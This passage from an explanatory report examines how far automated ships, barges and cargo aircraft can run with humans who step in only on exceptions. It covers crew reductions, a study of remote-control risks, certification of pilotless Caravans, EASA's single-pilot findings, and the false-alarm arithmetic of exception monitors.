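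The first crew reductions Kuwahara describes are smaller than that. A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six people standing navigation watches, two at a time in three shifts. If the system replaced one person on each shift, the ship would need only three watchkeepers, with one still on the bridge at all times. He would also station the chief engineer ashore, as Massterly has done.

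The foundation has also described its long-term goal in two ways that differ more than they appear to. In March 2026, it wanted autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040, which the Japanese ships could achieve with officers on every bridge. In August, in an update on its presentation to IMO, the Nippon Foundation (2026) wrote of making half of the coastal fleet crewless by 2040.

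Two ROCs support the four ships, one in the Furuno Electric building in Nishinomiya and one in a trailer about seven metres long that a truck can tow away from a disaster. Staff there monitor several ships at once and help with navigation and decisions when needed. The foundation calls this a world first. Massterly already had approval for two ships per operator five months earlier, but that approval covered engineering, while the Japanese claim is about navigation support. Shore teams have not replaced the people on the bridge in either country.

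### Job by job

Norway's Massterly began by moving the engine watch ashore, while a crew on the bridge continued to navigate. The Japanese consortium instead began by automating much of the navigation and left most of the engineering on board.

| Job | Norwegian ships, mid-2026 | Japanese ships, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine watch | Chief engineer ashore, one for three ships | On board; Genbu's design adds engine monitoring from shore |
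| Lookout | Bridge crew | Sensors, with the crew reading lights, shapes, sound signals and radio |
| Avoiding collisions | Bridge crew on board and able to take control | Software plans and steers while the crew supervises |
| Docking and mooring | Robot arms moor Yara Birkeland | Automatic berthing shown on the ferry |
| Fire and other emergencies | Crew on board; engineers can travel out from the ROC | Crew on board |

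The last row may be the hardest to change. In October 2025 the crew of Genbu held an engine-room fire drill in port to test whether six people could handle an emergency. According to a presentation published by JSTRA, Japan's ship technology research association, the master took command, counted the crew, called the coast guard and warned other ships. Three people closed dampers and doors, and one of them also directed the work at the scene. The first engineer inspected the fire, and the chief engineer released carbon dioxide to smother it. The planners set a guideline of ten minutes for everything up to the release.

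Automated steering makes none of these tasks easier. The chief engineer has a central part in the drill, but both countries want to move that job ashore first. Either someone else on board has to learn that part, or the ship needs equipment that can fight the fire by itself. According to the presentation, fully uncrewed ships may need such equipment. If a company cuts its watchkeepers from six to three, the size of the crew may then depend on the fire plan rather than on navigation.

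### Dutch barges and the lost connection

On inland waterways, companies have tried a more direct approach, in which a skipper in an ROC steers the barge by remote control. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the main waterways, asked the research institute MARIN what could go wrong. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) listed a skipper's tasks in the wheelhouse, then assumed that nobody was there and every task had to be possible from shore. They observed the work twice in the port of Rotterdam, once on board and once in an ROC, and recorded it with eye-tracking glasses. They also analysed operating data from a remotely controlled vessel and held a meeting of experts.

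They define a risk as a sequence of events that may end with someone failing at a task, because they consider accidents in such a complicated system too unpredictable to work back from. The result is a list of ways the work can fail, with measures against each, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many more or fewer collisions to expect.

The study has eleven risk areas, each a task that can go wrong:

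1. planning the voyage
2. briefing the operators ashore and in the wheelhouse about the plan
3. changing over control between wheelhouse and ROC
4. monitoring the depth of water under the keel
5. monitoring traffic
6. spotting and assessing obstacles
7. keeping track of the vessel's own position and progress
8. monitoring the weather
9. monitoring other surroundings, such as the limits set by bridges and locks
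10. monitoring and controlling steering and propulsion
11. monitoring fire detection

The study's most consequential finding concerns link loss, which it covers under changeover of control. If the connection fails completely, nobody is steering, so Schipper and Hijdra conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. They call total connection failure a critical concern "unless proven otherwise", so companies must prove that their links or fallbacks are good enough.

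This weakens the business case, because a barge with a skipper ashore still needs someone in the wheelhouse. Schipper and Hijdra see some room for savings, since the person on board might not need a skipper's full certificate, and they recommend research into a lower qualification. But that person must be able to take the wheel of a moving barge at short notice, which is the part of the job that needs the most skill.

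The study has a narrow base, because only one company in the Netherlands could offer remote control of barges at the time, for a few vessels sailing under experimental permits. The study explicitly does not evaluate any supplier's system. Still, its argument about link loss applies to any vessel that relies on a person ashore and has no safe behaviour of its own, and it is stronger on a busy river than on open water. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that an inland container vessel has since navigated through the port of Rotterdam autonomously. The fallback would need that kind of ability, but the vessel would also have to switch to it unaided when the link failed.

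### Exceptions that the crew settles unnoticed

Having a crew on board makes a trial safer, but also makes it a poor test of what would happen without them. Suppose an officer on one of the Japanese ships sees a fishing boat behaving oddly and rightly alters course a little, half a minute before the system would have raised an alert. The log shows a smooth voyage, and unless someone records the correction and the reason for it, nobody learns whether the system would have handled the situation. Supervision by the engineer in Horten is a poor test for the same reason, because the engineer can ask the bridge team to go and look at something.

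Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, has planned for part of this. Its *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項* proposes recording how the crew responds to alarms, what work they do, the traffic and weather at the time, and the watchkeepers' own observations. Alarm records contain only the exceptions the system detected, so the observations may be more valuable. The ministry's two questions are whether the ship could sail without trouble and how the crew's workload changed. MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) announced an interim report on workload for a panel meeting on 5 August 2026. A crew of three would welcome a lower workload, but measuring workload doesn't show how often they had to intervene.

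Most of the favourable evidence also comes from organisations with a stake in the projects. The Nippon Foundation paid more than 80% of the roughly 10 billion yen that each stage of MEGURI2040 cost, and Massterly's project reports its own milestones. The ministry and ClassNK inspected the Japanese ships independently, but approved them for use with a crew.

Seven ships on coastal and fjord routes will also encounter few rare events in a year or two. The Norwegian crossings repeat the same short stretch of water, which makes them easier to automate but less informative about other places. Neither programme includes long ocean passages, where one person could most plausibly look after several ships. A useful next step would be to try Kuwahara's concept as he describes it, with the officers leaving the bridge on a quiet stretch of coast but staying on board. The company would publish how often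 the system called them back, how often they returned without being called, and what they found.

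## How close are cargo aircraft to flying with a pilot who acts only on exceptions?

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a cargo aircraft with nobody on board in November 2023. Three years later, the FAA had still not certified the company's system, and Reliable does not appear to have carried paying freight without a pilot in the cockpit. A competitor made the longest recent journey by a comparable aircraft with a pilot on board who could take over, much like the crews on the Norwegian and Japanese ships.

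Aviation companies are working on three different arrangements, and they are at very different stages.

| Arrangement | Who responds to an exception | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board, one pilot on the ground | The remote pilot, who also answers air traffic control on normal flights | Demonstrations in the United States |
| One pilot on board, automation in every phase of flight | The pilot on board | Reliable is giving the FAA its evidence and hopes for approval in 2028 |
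| Airliner with one of its two pilots resting during cruise | The pilot at the controls, who can wake the other | European researchers could not show that it is as safe as having both pilots on duty |

### An autopilot for the whole flight

Reliable fits its system to the Cessna 208 Caravan, a small turboprop that carries next-day parcels to towns without much air service. Reliable's chief executive told a US House subcommittee that the manufacturer had delivered more than 3,000 Caravans (Rose, 2025, *Statement of Robert W. Rose*). Using an existing aircraft simplifies approval, because the FAA already knows the airframe and can concentrate on the automation.

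Reliable Robotics' autopilot stays on from taxi to landing. FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight* describes how it operates the control surfaces and engine, with backup hardware and software. The remote pilot redirects the aircraft by changing the flight plan rather than steering, and the autopilot follows the new plan. In 2023 tests, the company used this method to reroute the aircraft, change its speed at short notice and avoid simulated weather, with a test pilot on board each time.

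The aircraft also needs a substitute for a pilot looking out of the window. Reliable's detect-and-avoid system combines a radar on the aircraft with ACAS X, the FAA's newer collision-avoidance software, and manoeuvres away from traffic automatically. The radar is needed because not all aircraft broadcast their position. Rose cited a US Government Accountability Office finding that only 71% of registered aircraft had working equipment for this, which left about 65,000 without it. Gliders, balloons and ultralights don't have to carry it. They stay out of the busiest airspace, but a Caravan serving small airports without control towers would meet them.

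Two satellite networks connect the aircraft to its pilot, with ground radio links added around busy airports, according to Oxford's *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (2026). The networks use satellites in different orbits, so a problem with one doesn't necessarily affect the other. If every link fails, the aircraft has to follow its own procedure to finish the flight.

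### Controllers call on normal flights too

The remote pilot would have regular work even if the autopilot never needed help. Reliable intends its Caravan to fly under instrument flight rules, in which air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving each one clearances and instructions. Oxford reports that the remote pilot is responsible for responding to the controllers. A controller may ask for a new heading or altitude several times on an ordinary flight, and expects a prompt answer.

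This arrangement therefore falls short of supervision by exception as defined earlier, because the pilot is not free to do other things while waiting for an alert. Automating the flying reduces the pilot's workload, but the pilot must still listen to the radio throughout the flight unless the aircraft can also receive and carry out instructions. Controllers already send some instructions as text over a data link, which a computer can read more reliably than speech, but this would not settle who may accept a clearance.

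The voice connection is also a weak point. In September 2026 the ground pilot of another automated Caravan spoke to controllers through the aircraft's own radios. With that design, losing the link to the aircraft would probably also cut the pilot off from the controllers. Rose asked Congress to have the FAA build a direct voice connection on the ground between remote pilots and controllers.

### Twelve minutes without anyone on board

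On 21 November 2023, Reliable's Caravan taxied out at Hollister in California, took off, flew a circuit and landed, all in about 12 minutes. Danah Tommalieh supervised it from the company's headquarters 50 miles (80 km) away. According to Aviation Week, a team of visual observers supported her from the ground, and four FAA safety inspectors attended.

The flight showed that the aircraft could complete every phase without a pilot to catch mistakes. It was a weaker test of the other demands of a cargo flight. The weather had little chance to change during twelve minutes around one airport, and the observers could presumably warn of other traffic, so the aircraft did not have to rely on its own detection.

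The next step was a federal programme that lets companies try new kinds of aircraft in ordinary airspace and collects data for the FAA's future rules. In March 2026, the FAA selected a project by Reliable and the City of Albuquerque as one of eight. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) said in June that test operations were due to begin in August. On 22 October, Daleo (2026) reported in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that they had begun at Albuquerque International Sunport, a much more realistic setting than Hollister because civil and military aircraft share controlled airspace there.

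However, the FAA did not disclose whether a safety pilot was on board, as AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* pointed out, or how long the flight lasted. Reliable may therefore have repeated its 2023 achievement in busier airspace, or it may have gone back to flying with a pilot as backup. A backup pilot would be a reasonable precaution at New Mexico's largest commercial airport, but would make the flight much weaker evidence that the pilot can be removed.

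### Has anyone paid for a flight?

Reliable owns a cargo airline, Reliable Airlines, which has six Caravans and flies freight from Albuquerque six days a week. This commercial service is separate from the company's automated flights and evidently has pilots in the cockpit, since Rose testified in December 2025 that the airline would start remotely piloted cargo flights within two years.

Reliable Robotics plans to fly automated cargo services from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, under the federal programme. In April 2026, it announced that autonomous cargo operations would begin that year. DroneXL, a drone industry website, predicted the first paid uncrewed flight before the end of the summer. AVweb described the October flight as a demonstration and the cargo routes as still planned.

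The first paid flight may come before certification, since Daleo's article lists commercial services ahead of certification among the programme's aims. Such a flight would show that the FAA was willing to allow it under particular restrictions. Its significance would depend heavily on those restrictions and on whether a pilot was in the cockpit.

### Certification starts with a pilot on board

Reim's *FAA OKs Reliable Robotics’ Certification Basis For Autoflight* describes the steps to FAA approval. The FAA and the company first agree on the certification basis, which is the set of safety requirements that apply. They then agree on how the company can show that the aircraft meets those requirements, and on a detailed plan for testing each system. The company does the tests and analyses, and the FAA checks the results before deciding whether to grant approval.

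Reliable has finished planning for certification. The FAA accepted its certification plan in June 2023, and by the time of Rose's testimony it had also agreed to the certification basis and the means of compliance. The company has been submitting evidence since then. Agreeing first on how to test the system is progress, because the regulator might otherwise reject the results, but it falls far short of accepting that the system is safe.

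Reliable expects to certify a version with a pilot on board first. Reim reports that the original certification basis covered an autopilot working continuously through all phases, with a single pilot remaining for "abnormal procedures". In October 2026, Rose said he expected certification of the version with a pilot on board in 18 to 24 months, and that moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

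*Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million For Autonomous Flight* (Alcock, 2026) gives 2028 as the company's target for certifying the system, and DroneXL took that to mean an uncrewed Caravan. But counting from October 2026, Rose's estimates put the version with a pilot on board between April and October 2028 and the remotely piloted version in late 2029 at the earliest.

An onboard pilot who handles only abnormal procedures comes closest to supervision by exception, at least in controlling the aircraft. The pilot can still smell smoke, hear a rough engine and look outside, and needs no data link to take over. But a Caravan already flies with one pilot, so the airline saves no labour and the argument for buying this version has to rest on safety. Reliable says the autopilot will greatly reduce two common kinds of fatal accident, in which pilots lose control of an aircraft or fly a working one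 into the ground. That is plausible for an autopilot that always tracks its position relative to the terrain and doesn't get disoriented in cloud, but the company gives no accident rate for automated flights.

The US military can approve aircraft separately. DroneXL reports that the Department of Defense has judged Reliable's fully uncrewed system airworthy for military use, and the Air Force has signed a $17.4 million contract with the company. Goldstein wrote in *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force* that tests on an uncrewed Caravan would start in mid-2026. Military flights could supply useful operating hours, but military approval doesn't allow an airline to carry parcels with the system.

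### Across the United States without touching the controls

Joby Aviation, better known for its electric air taxi, has another automated Caravan. It acquired the system in 2024 when it bought Xwing's autonomy division. In September 2026, the aircraft finished a month-long tour from California to North Carolina, covering 3,199 miles (5,148 km) in stages. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs.

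The trans-USA flight was a far broader test than a circuit at Hollister. Case's *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* reports that the aircraft handled taxiing, take-off and landing at a series of airports, some new to it, and changed course around thunderstorms. A pilot on the ground, at times 3,738 km away, remained in charge, talked to air traffic controllers and could update the flight plan.

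A human could still have intervened on a flight with "no control inputs". If the ground pilot saw a storm ahead and drew a new route, a person made that decision even though the safety pilot never touched the controls. Nothing published about the tour gives the number of times the ground pilot changed the plan, or how many of those changes the system prompted. K Line's figure of 96% for its car carrier has the same limitation.

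Joby reports a total of more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours, only about as many hours as one airline pilot flies in a year. That is enough to find common software problems but too little to say much about rare ones.

Other projects are at an earlier stage or have a different purpose. Elroy Air demonstrated a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana in August 2026, according to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026). Merlin, like Reliable, develops software to automate existing Cessna aircraft. Merlin and the manufacturer Textron have unveiled the SkyCourier UX, which would carry about 2.7 tonnes from rough runways. Logupdate Africa's *The Rise of autonomous cargo aircraft* describes it as a concept for military cargo, so it provides no evidence yet about civil freight.

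### Letting one airline pilot sleep

Large airliners and freighters need at least two pilots, and long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one of two pilots sleeps during cruise while the other flies alone. The pilot at the controls watches continuously, and the sleeping pilot is on call for exceptions, so research on this proposal is unusually relevant to automated ships and trains as well as cargo aircraft.

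FlightGlobal reported a suggestion that the A350 freighter could be a "candidate" for single-pilot operation, although Airbus was not developing the aircraft specifically for that purpose.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a three-year study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results. In the concept studied, one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes. The researchers worked out how having one pilot asleep would change about 25 situations, such as a fuel leak, a fire or a call from a controller. They also ran two experiments in airliner simulators, one on fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, and one on handling normal flight and failures alone.

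In normal flight, the lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable but were bored, and 80% of the crews in the fatigue experiment reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, which a second pilot would normally notice. Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulation in which a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation, and they found no equipment that could detect it as well as a person. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but most freighters have no cabin crew. This makes incapacitation harder to guard against on cargo flights than on passenger flights, although cargo flights carry fewer people.

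A pilot woken to deal with a problem may not be much help at first, because grogginess after waking, called *sleep inertia*, can last up to 35 minutes. (Rødseth and colleagues allowed a ship's sleeping crew 20 minutes to be ready to act.) The procedure in the experiments kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, but most participants had difficulty following it, and they found it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit and wait during an emergency. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet is worse still, because the pilot has only about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act effectively.

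In one seemingly more favourable result, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period. But because the experiment had few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, it provides little evidence about the hardest case, in which the fire itself wakes the pilot.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. The pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots use the toilet every two hours or slightly longer on average. During 150 minutes alone, some will need to leave the seat while the only other pilot is still asleep or groggy.

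### Who has to prove what

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted the same conclusion, using today's cockpits as its reference. It named five areas of concern: incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, missing cross-checks and physiological needs.

This does not show that the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and help with briefings, but gave no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. A manufacturer could fairly object that the study judged its plans without the equipment meant to make them safe. Still, it seems right that the burden of proof is on the manufacturers, because they are asking to remove a safeguard and could have supplied the details.

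Airbus acknowledged the report's conclusions and said that a well-rested, competent pilot would be in command for the foreseeable future, according to a statement quoted in AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). This wording would still allow one pilot to rest while another is in command. The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, called the report a "reality check" and warned that the motives for reducing crews remained. The international pilots' federation said the report was not a final verdict, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

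Pilots' associations have jobs to protect. In an earlier position paper, the European Cockpit Association argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. But the study gives some support to the associations' doubts about the economics. Companies would have to pay for new systems and training, and Rutten and colleagues expected no financial gain unless regulators also let crews work longer, and they saw no sign of this happening.

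EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and prove it first on flights with two pilots on duty. It told AFM that flying an airliner with only one pilot for the whole flight was not foreseeable in the next decade. Testing with a full crew is cautious, but it has the same drawback as testing automated ships with officers on the bridge.

None of this counts directly against Reliable's Caravan with a pilot on board. An airliner loses its cross-check when one of its two pilots goes to sleep, but a Caravan flown by one pilot has no such cross-check to begin with, so automation adds a safeguard. The comparison becomes much harder when Reliable removes that pilot too.

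### The part of the job that isn't flying

Cargo flights eliminate some of a pilot's other tasks, such as deciding whether to divert for a sick passenger or dealing with an unruly one, but most of the rest remain.

Handling weather takes judgement as well as detection. Radar can show a thunderstorm, but icing, volcanic ash and clear-air turbulence are harder to detect, and their severity can be difficult to judge. The pilot also has to weigh a detour against the remaining fuel and the weather at other airports. A remote pilot can do much of this, perhaps with better forecasts than the cockpit provides, but can't look out at a cloud or feel the first bumps.

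Faults are harder to handle when they trigger no alarm. Rutten and colleagues give the example of false satellite-navigation signals, which can make the aircraft show a wrong but believable position. Because no reading is out of range, it takes an alert pilot to notice that something doesn't fit, and a system that calls a human only after detecting an exception would not call anyone.

A crew diagnosing smoke from an unknown source may have only a smell to go on. They switch off part of the electrical or air-conditioning system, watch whether the smoke changes, then try another part. With nobody aboard, sensors have to detect what the crew would have smelled, and the remote pilot needs a way to isolate each system from the ground without cutting off the data link or the flight computers. The designers have to foresee every switch the pilot might need, because nobody on the aircraft can operate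 one they left out of the remote controls.

### Errors leave a record and rescues often don't

Supporters of automation point to the accidents that pilots cause, and an autopilot that prevents those accidents would save lives. But accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. If a pilot notices a false position, works out which instrument to trust and lands normally, there is no accident to count.

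In the European study's failure experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was noticed only after the resting pilot had returned and the two went through the decision together. A real flight would have landed safely, so the accident record would have included neither the first pilot's error nor the second pilot's help in correcting it.

To compare automation with pilots properly, one needs both numbers. Let $E$ be the accidents per million flights that automation would prevent, and $R$ the flights per million that an onboard pilot now saves from an accident. Let $h$ be the share of those flights that the automation or a remote pilot would save as well. Leaving aside any new accidents that the automation causes, removing the pilot makes flying safer only if

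$$E > R(1-h), \quad \text{or} \quad h > 1 - \frac{E}{R}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that automation would prevent two accidents per million flights. If pilots rescue 20 flights per million, the automation must save more than 90% of those flights to reduce accidents overall, and if they rescue 200, it must save more than 99%. The case for an empty cockpit therefore depends heavily on $R$, the rate at which pilots rescue flights, which accident investigators do not measure.

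The European study doesn't give a rate either. Many pilots in its survey reported falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so, which suggests that crews cover for each other fairly often. But most of those flights would probably have ended safely anyway. A better estimate would need cockpit observers on ordinary flights or detailed reports from crews, and someone would have to judge what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. That judgement is uncertain, and pilots and manufacturers have reasons to bias it in opposite directions.

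Automated flights with a safety pilot on board offer a more direct test, because the pilot can record every correction and engineers can replay the situation in a simulator without that correction. Joby's safety pilot did not need to make any corrections by hand in 5,148 km, which is encouraging. But even if pilots rescued 200 flights per million, that would be only one in 5,000. Joby's whole programme has flown a little over 400 flights, so it would probably not have included a rescue even at that rate.

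## How does the machine detect an exception and alert someone?

Unlike the safety pilot on Joby's Caravan, an operator who is busy with something else can't notice trouble without an alert. Supervision by exception therefore depends on the machine recognising a departure from nominal conditions and getting a person's attention in time. This is easy when the wind passes a fixed limit, but much harder when every instrument reads normally and the machine must interpret the scene to recognise the danger.

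### Measured limits and equipment health

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a limit. A ship can check the wind, its own speed and its position against the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). It can check its data link the same way, and IMO lists bandwidth, delay and data integrity among the factors that matter. Engineers can easily test a limit check, for example by feeding in a wind speed just above the limit and seeing whether the alert goes off.

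A limit check misses any condition that no sensor measures, and it gives no sign of failure if a sensor reads too low. It can also miss dangerous combinations of conditions. For example, wind, waves and traffic may each be just within their limits but together be more than the ship can handle. The check catches this only if the designers set a joint limit.

Health monitoring looks for signs that a part is about to fail. Rio Tinto's hot-bearing detectors do this by measuring a single temperature. For ships, *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites research on finding engine and propulsion faults from vibration and other machinery signals. Such software can give early warning of a part that wears out gradually, but not of one that breaks suddenly, and if it was trained on past faults it may not recognise a new kind. A ship can also be in danger when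 its machinery is healthy, since a working rudder will follow a wrong command.

### Sensors that disagree

A false but plausible satellite position, the example from the European airliner study, passes both of these checks. To catch the error, the machine needs a second source, such as radar ranges to known landmarks or a position calculated from speed and heading. If the two positions diverge, at least one is wrong. With three sources, the one that differs from the other two is probably faulty, and the ship can keep navigating by those two.

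Engineers use the same idea for software. They train several models separately and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

Cross-checking misses errors that the sources share. Two satellite receivers on the same mast may accept the same false signal and agree, and models trained on the same pictures may all misclassify a swimmer as a buoy. Sources can also disagree when neither is faulty, since radar can pick up a vessel in fog that a camera can't. Designers therefore have to tolerate some disagreement, and errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected.

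### Inputs unlike the training data

Nobody can write down the limits of software that learned from examples as they would a maximum wind speed. Christensen and colleagues point out that the software's range of competence is only implicit in its training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* measures how much each new input differs from earlier examples and raises an alert if the difference is too large.

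Christensen and colleagues tried a monitor of this kind on images of ships and harbours. They adapted it from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), in which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues paired a fast detector that runs all the time with a slower model that assesses whatever the detector flags. The maritime version of the detector works in four steps:

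1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes the camera image in one sentence, keeping to what matters for navigation.
2. A second model turns the sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings.
3. The software compares the new embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary scenes and calculates a score for how unusual it is.
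4. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert.

If $e$ is the new embedding and $e_i$ are the ordinary ones, the score is

$$s = 1 - \max_i \cos(e, e_i),$$

which is close to zero when at least one ordinary scene closely resembles the new one. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes, each compared with all the others, fell below it.

The monitor flagged all ten test images that the researchers had edited to include a hazard, such as a burning dock, ice sheets or floating containers. It also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. Ten hazards are too few to establish a detection rate, because a monitor that catches only three in four would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 tests. The false alarms look like a bigger problem. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate would mean 72 to 144 false alerts an hour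 if each flagged image raised its own alert. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but the monitor would miss more hazards.

Any test of this kind measures how unusual a scene is, not how dangerous it is. It may trigger on an oddly painted ferry and miss a hazard in a familiar-looking scene. If the one-sentence description leaves out a small flag, no later step can recover it.

### Normal readings, abnormal meaning

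Divers put up a blue-and-white flag to warn boats that people are under the water. Radar may show only a buoy in clear water, so a system that plans by distance alone could pass close by. Japan's automated ships have a similar gap, so their crews still read the lights and shapes on fishing boats.

Christensen and colleagues, mostly at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Stanford, tested whether vision-language models can fill it. Most of their study concerns the moments after an alert. The model received an image of an abnormal scene and had to explain it, then choose a short, cautious manoeuvre. The results therefore show how well the models understand odd scenes, which a good monitor would also need to do, but not how reliably they would raise the alert.

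The study used 40 harbour scenes taken from a five-metre research vessel. Ten had a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire, and ten a sign, such as one marking a restricted area. The flags and people were real, while an image generator added the fires and signs. Each image had up to 15 numbered paths drawn over open water, and the model could choose one of them or hold position.

Fast models explained the scenes almost as well as slow ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds and GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting scored the same in 7.1 seconds. With more reasoning, GPT-5 took 30 seconds and reached 0.87. (Another language model did the marking, by comparing each answer with a description written by a person.)

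Models did much worse on some hazards than the averages suggest. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% were among the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% for fires. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or missed it altogether. The researchers attribute this mainly to the flags being small and rare, but acknowledge that edited images may be easier. The study can't separate the two explanations because all the fires and signs were edited into the images, while all the flags and swimmers were real.

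Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged each image, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. Each model's choice was the majority of three attempts.

| Method | Acceptable choices in 40 scenes | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 7 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard (right) | 50% | None |
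| Always hold position | 45% | None |

The faster GPT-5 setting beat the starboard rule by only four scenes, which could easily be chance. The slower setting did better, but its margin of error also overlaps with those of both simple rules.

Each of the ten fire scenes was followed by a simulated minute of movement at one knot. The slower setting's paths left the boat an average of 3.5 m further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 m closer. Much of that average gain came from one scene, in which the boat ended up 19.5 m further away. In the worst scene it ended up 0.9 m closer. Stopping would have kept the distance unchanged.

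The field run was five trips in a sheltered harbour with a diver's flag on a buoy. The researchers raised each alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator ashore then took over with a joystick. The trips showed that the sequence from alert to takeover can work on a real boat, but they did not test the monitor.

The study used a single forward camera in one harbour and did not cover night, rain or glare. The models ran on remote servers, so a ship that lost its link would lose access to them, possibly when it needed them most. The study suggests trying smaller models that could run on board. It tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well recognise more, but someone would still have to measure how often they raise an alert over thousands of hours of uneventful sailing.

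### Why most alerts can be false

Even a monitor that seldom makes a mistake can produce mostly false alerts if real exceptions are rare enough. Here is an example with invented numbers. A monitor checks a ship once a minute, and a real exception occurs every 500 hours, or once in 30,000 checks. Let $f$ be the chance of a false alarm at each check and $d$ the share of real exceptions that the monitor detects. The share of alerts that are real is then

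$$\frac{d}{d + 30{,}000f}.$$

With 95% detection, the result depends on the false-alarm chance as follows.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms per real exception | Average time between false alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 69 days | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 7 days | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 17 hours | 3% |

Better detection would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. In the middle row, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase that share from 24% to 25%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm chance would have to be about 1 in 32,000. The harbour monitor's 4% false-alarm rate would produce 1,200 false alarms for each real exception, even if the monitor checked only once a minute.

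Designers can require several abnormal results in a row before the system alerts anyone. If errors were independent, a monitor that is wrong 4% of the time would be wrong three times in a row only about once in 16,000 tries. But errors usually aren't independent, because a crane that looks strange in one image will still look strange in the next. Waiting for confirmation also uses part of the time budget.

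### What false alarms and misses do to people

Designers usually accept false alarms so that the system misses fewer real events. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which thresholds are so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm and most alarms are false. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe the same choice in sonar software for detecting underwater mines.

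People who hear many false alarms may trust the system less and respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Experiments have given mixed results on how strongly this depends on the number of false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people looking for road hazards ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something.

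Missed exceptions cause trouble when the system is otherwise very reliable. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor too little when the automation is highly reliable. In one experiment the paper cites, participants caught more of the automation's failures when failures were more frequent, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Under supervision by exception, the operator isn't supposed to be monitoring, so if the machine misses an exception, there may be no other safeguard.

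These findings don't directly establish an acceptable false-alarm rate for a cargo ship, because a driver in a simulator may hear dozens of warnings in an hour and has only seconds to react to each. In the middle row of the table, the operator of one ship would get a false alarm about once a week and could spend ten minutes on each, even though three out of four alerts were false. The bottom row, with a false alarm every 17 hours and a real one every three weeks, seems much more likely to lead the operator to dismiss alerts. Each additional ship the operator monitored would add its own false alarms.

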